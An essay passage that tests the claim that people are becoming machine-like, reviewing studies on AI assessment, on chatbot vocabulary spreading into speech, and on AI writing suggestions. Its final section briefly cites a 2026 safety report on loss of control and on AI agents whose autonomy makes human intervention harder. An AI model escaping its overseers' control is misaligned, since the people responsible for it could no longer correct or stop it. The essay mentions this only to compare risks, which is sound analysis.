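When Frischmann and Selinger published their book in 2018, they could still assume that conversation separated people from machines. Turing had predicted that by 2000 an interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and Frischmann and Selinger noted that this hadn't quite happened. It has since happened in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), where interrogators talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators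 judged it to be the human 73% of the time.

Since the interrogators had to choose one of the two, they passed over the real human in the same 73% of cases. Read as a reversed Turing test, this would be an alarming result, with nearly three-quarters of the humans taken for machines, even though they had done nothing unusual. The result depends on how similar the human and the machine seem, which can change when either of them changes. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and a participant didn't become more or less mechanical by facing GPT-4.5 instead.

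Frischmann and Selinger insist on a simple machine as the baseline, which helps here because a simple machine doesn't improve from year to year. But this baseline would also hide adaptation to the newest machines. If people are now adapting to language models, they might be picking up a fluent, polite and well-organised way of writing, which would look thoroughly human next to a simple script.

A comparison over time would avoid some of this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge can tell greetings written in 1995 from the output of a fixed script 80% of the time, but manages only 60% with greetings written in 2025. The script is the same, so the human greetings must have changed. If the experimenter then replaces the script with a current language model and the judge's score falls to 50%, the last ten points are due to the machine. Without the test of the 2025 greetings against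 the script, the experimenter would see a 30-point fall and not know how much of it was due to the machine.

Even so, the medium might explain the 20 points. People in 1995 wrote on cards and people in 2025 typed on phones, and someone who types "HBD" may still fill a card if given one. Experimenters would therefore have to compare settings as well. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a workplace that steers its staff towards perfectly rational decisions. In their example, the staff might be indistinguishable from machines only at work, or they might remain so after they leave. Only the lasting change would meet Kaeser's off-switch criterion.

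A call centre would be a good place to try this. Researchers could test new recruits before their first shift and again a year later, first on the phones and then at home with questions unrelated to work. They would also need a comparison group of applicants who took other jobs, in case the work attracts people who already talk like machines. If judges mistook the agents for machines only on the phones, the script would explain it. If judges also did so at home, more often than before the agents started and more often than with the comparison group, that would be good evidence that the job had changed them.

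The judges' standards are harder to keep constant. Someone who has read chatbot prose for years may find a formal letter from 1995 suspiciously machine-like, because language models also write in complete and courteous sentences. A computer judge could apply fixed criteria, but its designers would have to decide beforehand what sounds human, and they could be wrong, as Schwarzenegger may have been about "I'll".

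## Is there evidence that people are adapting to machines?

Psychologists, economists and linguists have begun to measure how people change around AI. None set out to test Kaeser's thesis, and none measured whether people come to equate a good life with good functioning. Their results do help to distinguish people who behave differently only while a machine is assessing them from people who stay changed afterwards. This distinction is easy to miss in Kaeser's thesis, but his stronger claims require a lasting change.

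### Performing for an AI assessor

Software now often assesses job and college applicants before a person does. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested whether this affects how applicants describe themselves, in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Some were told that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the others that a person would. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each gap is a little under half a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily.

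In another study, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. Those who switched from a human assessor to an AI described themselves as more analytical the second time, and those who switched from an AI to a human as less analytical. People who expected no assessment rated themselves 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. Applicants evidently adjust their self-descriptions for human assessors too, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI.

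Participants presented themselves as more analytical to AI because they believed it values analysis over intuition, and a short writing task was enough to change this. When Goergen and colleagues asked them to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. When asked why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, participants presented themselves as less analytical to AI than to a human. An ingrained habit wouldn't change so easily, so this looks like strategic adjustment. People are also adjusting to their idea of AI, which may be as mistaken as Schwarzenegger's idea of how a machine talks.

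Most of the participants were paid online volunteers. Goergen and colleagues found the same shift when 1,789 people competed for real places in a research pool, but the evidence from ordinary hiring is weaker. Among 1,421 candidates who took a software company's recruitment tests, those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

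Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, add that candidates' self-presentations become more uniform. Greater uniformity would be standardised behaviour in the full sense, but a higher average doesn't establish it, since everyone could move up the scale by the same amount and remain as different as before. The studies also followed people for days rather than years, so they don't show whether someone who calls herself analytical in fifty applications might come to believe it. That change would interest Kaeser much more than how she describes herself to employers.

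AI assessment can also affect the work people produce. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. The ChatGPT group wrote more (251 characters per caption against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). At equal length, their captions were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI graded them. They were also nearly twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere. Workers competed for bonuses only against others with the same kind of grader, so a lenient grader would not have improved their chances.

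This fits Kaeser less well than it first seems to. The workers may have adopted what they took to be a machine's standard, that more is better, but they may also have stopped taking care over something no person would read.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies adapt their filings to the software that investors use to download them and score their tone. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used less language that algorithms score as negative. They estimated machine readership from automated downloads and from shareholdings by investors equipped with AI.

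Readership and tone could have changed together for an unrelated reason, so Cao and colleagues looked at two events. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, and in 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of context. Both events support the conclusion that companies were responding to the machines, since there would be no reason for a general drift towards cheerful prose to follow the release of new software.

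The adjustment was strongest where companies had more to gain, as one would expect of a calculated response. It also took place in documents, and a lawyer who removes the word "adverse" from an annual report may not change how they talk in everyday life.

Calculated change is harder to distinguish from lasting change when software assesses someone all the time. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research on online creators who depend on recommendation algorithms for their audience. Some believe that the algorithms favour provocation, so they produce clickbait or conspiracy-themed posts. Others leave toxic comments in place because they expect them to improve their ranking. A job applicant can stop performing when the application is over, but someone who posts every day is still being assessed, so her strategy becomes her ordinary way of working even if her own tastes never change.

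### Words that outlast the conversation

Unscripted speech is a better place to look for lasting change, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched it for words that ChatGPT favours when it edits human prose, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Their data now run to April 2026 and cover 824,634 podcast episodes. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022.

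Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. The share was just over 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, 9% above it in a sample covering all subjects, and slightly below it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

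Use of "delve" then fell, and in the most recent months it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology. By then people had started to recognise it as a chatbot's word, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Speakers can apparently cut back on a word once they know where it comes from, but they don't notice most of the words they pick up.

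Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but patchier rise in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or one or two extra uses in about a hundred hours of talk. Synonyms of the 20 words showed no overall change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI was the cause.

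Podcast hosts might have picked up such words from colleagues, or from articles that ChatGPT had helped to write. To test direct influence, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which they had instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

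This experiment comes closest to meeting Kaeser's off-switch criterion, because people still used the word after the machine was gone. It also fits his view that people mostly don't notice the habits they acquire. But three minutes is a short time, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as comparable to those other researchers have found in conversations between people. People also don't seem to have lost anything by saying "mug".

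### Suggestions and sameness

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, looked for standardisation in whole texts. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Just over half of them saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers converted each text into numbers representing its content and style, then used these to measure similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' more than the reverse.

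They also trained a program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. The program is much like the computer judge in a reversed Turing test, except that it distinguished Indians from Americans rather than people from machines.

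Human readers could also see the loss of detail. Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided described worship and particular rituals, while those who were given suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

However, the AI supplied about half of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted texts, and texts will resemble each other if the same program wrote half of each. Agarwal and colleagues did not have the participants write again without help. A person might accept a bland sentence about Diwali to save time and still describe the festival vividly to a friend.

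*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) analyzed news writing from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Between the two periods, words that AI overuses became 15.1% more common on average, while comparable words became 4.5% less common. The AI-associated words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. Interpreting these changes raises the same problem, since journalists may have absorbed the vocabulary or may have let AI write more of their copy.

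### Machines that adapt to people

Chatbots now do much of the adapting that users had to do when Petzold made his remark. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured how much users and ChatGPT adopted each other's language in real conversations in eight languages. Each side was scored on how much more likely it was to use a type of word when the other had just used it. In English, ChatGPT's score was about twice the users' for function words, such as pronouns and articles, and more than three times theirs for common nouns. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapted to one another in two collections of human conversations. Blevins studied only the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the human comparisons were all in English.

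Even if people adapt to a chatbot no more than to a friend, chatbots could make people talk more alike, because hundreds of millions of people use the same handful of chatbots, while one person's friends talk differently from another's. Yakura and colleagues compare this to early broadcasting, in which a few sources reached everyone. The effect might be limited when a chatbot mirrors its users, since each of them then has a somewhat different example to copy.

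People do seem to write differently to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study from Amazon, found that users' messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical than messages to chatbots, though no more informative. An AI model scored the messages. The difference is weak evidence that people are becoming machine-like unless they also become less polite to each other, which Zhang and Yu did not test. They treated the terse style as a problem for the software, and made a model 2.9% more accurate at working out what users wanted by training it on a wider range of styles.

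Software that understands ordinary language also makes exact keywords less important. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), which relies on the finding by Cao and colleagues, notes that a language model can process a company's whole annual report in a single pass. A job applicant screened by such a system has less need to guess the right keyword but still has a reason to guess what the system will rate highly. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026), a comparison of keyword-based and meaning-based screening on artificial CVs, warns that meaning-based tools may also encourage strategic phrasing, and the companies' response to BERT suggests that this is realistic.

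People also use what they learn about a system against it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) discusses TikTok users who follow accounts and share videos to steer the recommendations, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. These users have adapted to the algorithm by working out how it behaves, but they still pursue their own purposes, and their tactics can make its predictions less accurate. They are more like the self-willed workers Ure complained about than the dependable components he wanted.

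### Is adaptation the greater risk?

Even if all these changes were permanent, we would have to compare the likelihood and severity of both to know whether adaptation is worse than what capable machines might do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a useful reference for that comparison. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

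The experts group the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, which include harm to the labour market and, in IISD's summary, "risks to human autonomy". The last of these is close to Kaeser's concern. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. This would be more serious than a changed vocabulary, and could well be lasting. But a person who thinks less critically has not necessarily become more machine-like, and she may not judge her life by how well it functions.

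There is stronger evidence that people are already adapting to machines than that they are already losing control of them. ASIS International reports that experts disagree widely about loss of control and that some consider it implausible. But the experts also warn that regaining control could be extremely costly or impossible. The measured adaptations are mild by comparison, and several have proved reversible. Applicants changed their self-descriptions when the assessor changed, and the use of "delve" in podcasts fell back. Kaeser could fairly reply that these studies don't measure the harm he has in mind, which concerns how people understand themselves, but then they can't support his ranking either. Malicious use also counts against the ranking, because an attacker can do great damage with a machine that nobody mistakes for a person.

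The two dangers can also make each other worse. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI's output without enough scrutiny. Inside Privacy reports that the experts also expect AI agents, which act with little supervision, to make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. People used to accepting a system's output will be even slower to step in. The harm this habit does depends largely on what the system can do, so there is more reason to worry about human adaptation as machines become more capable.
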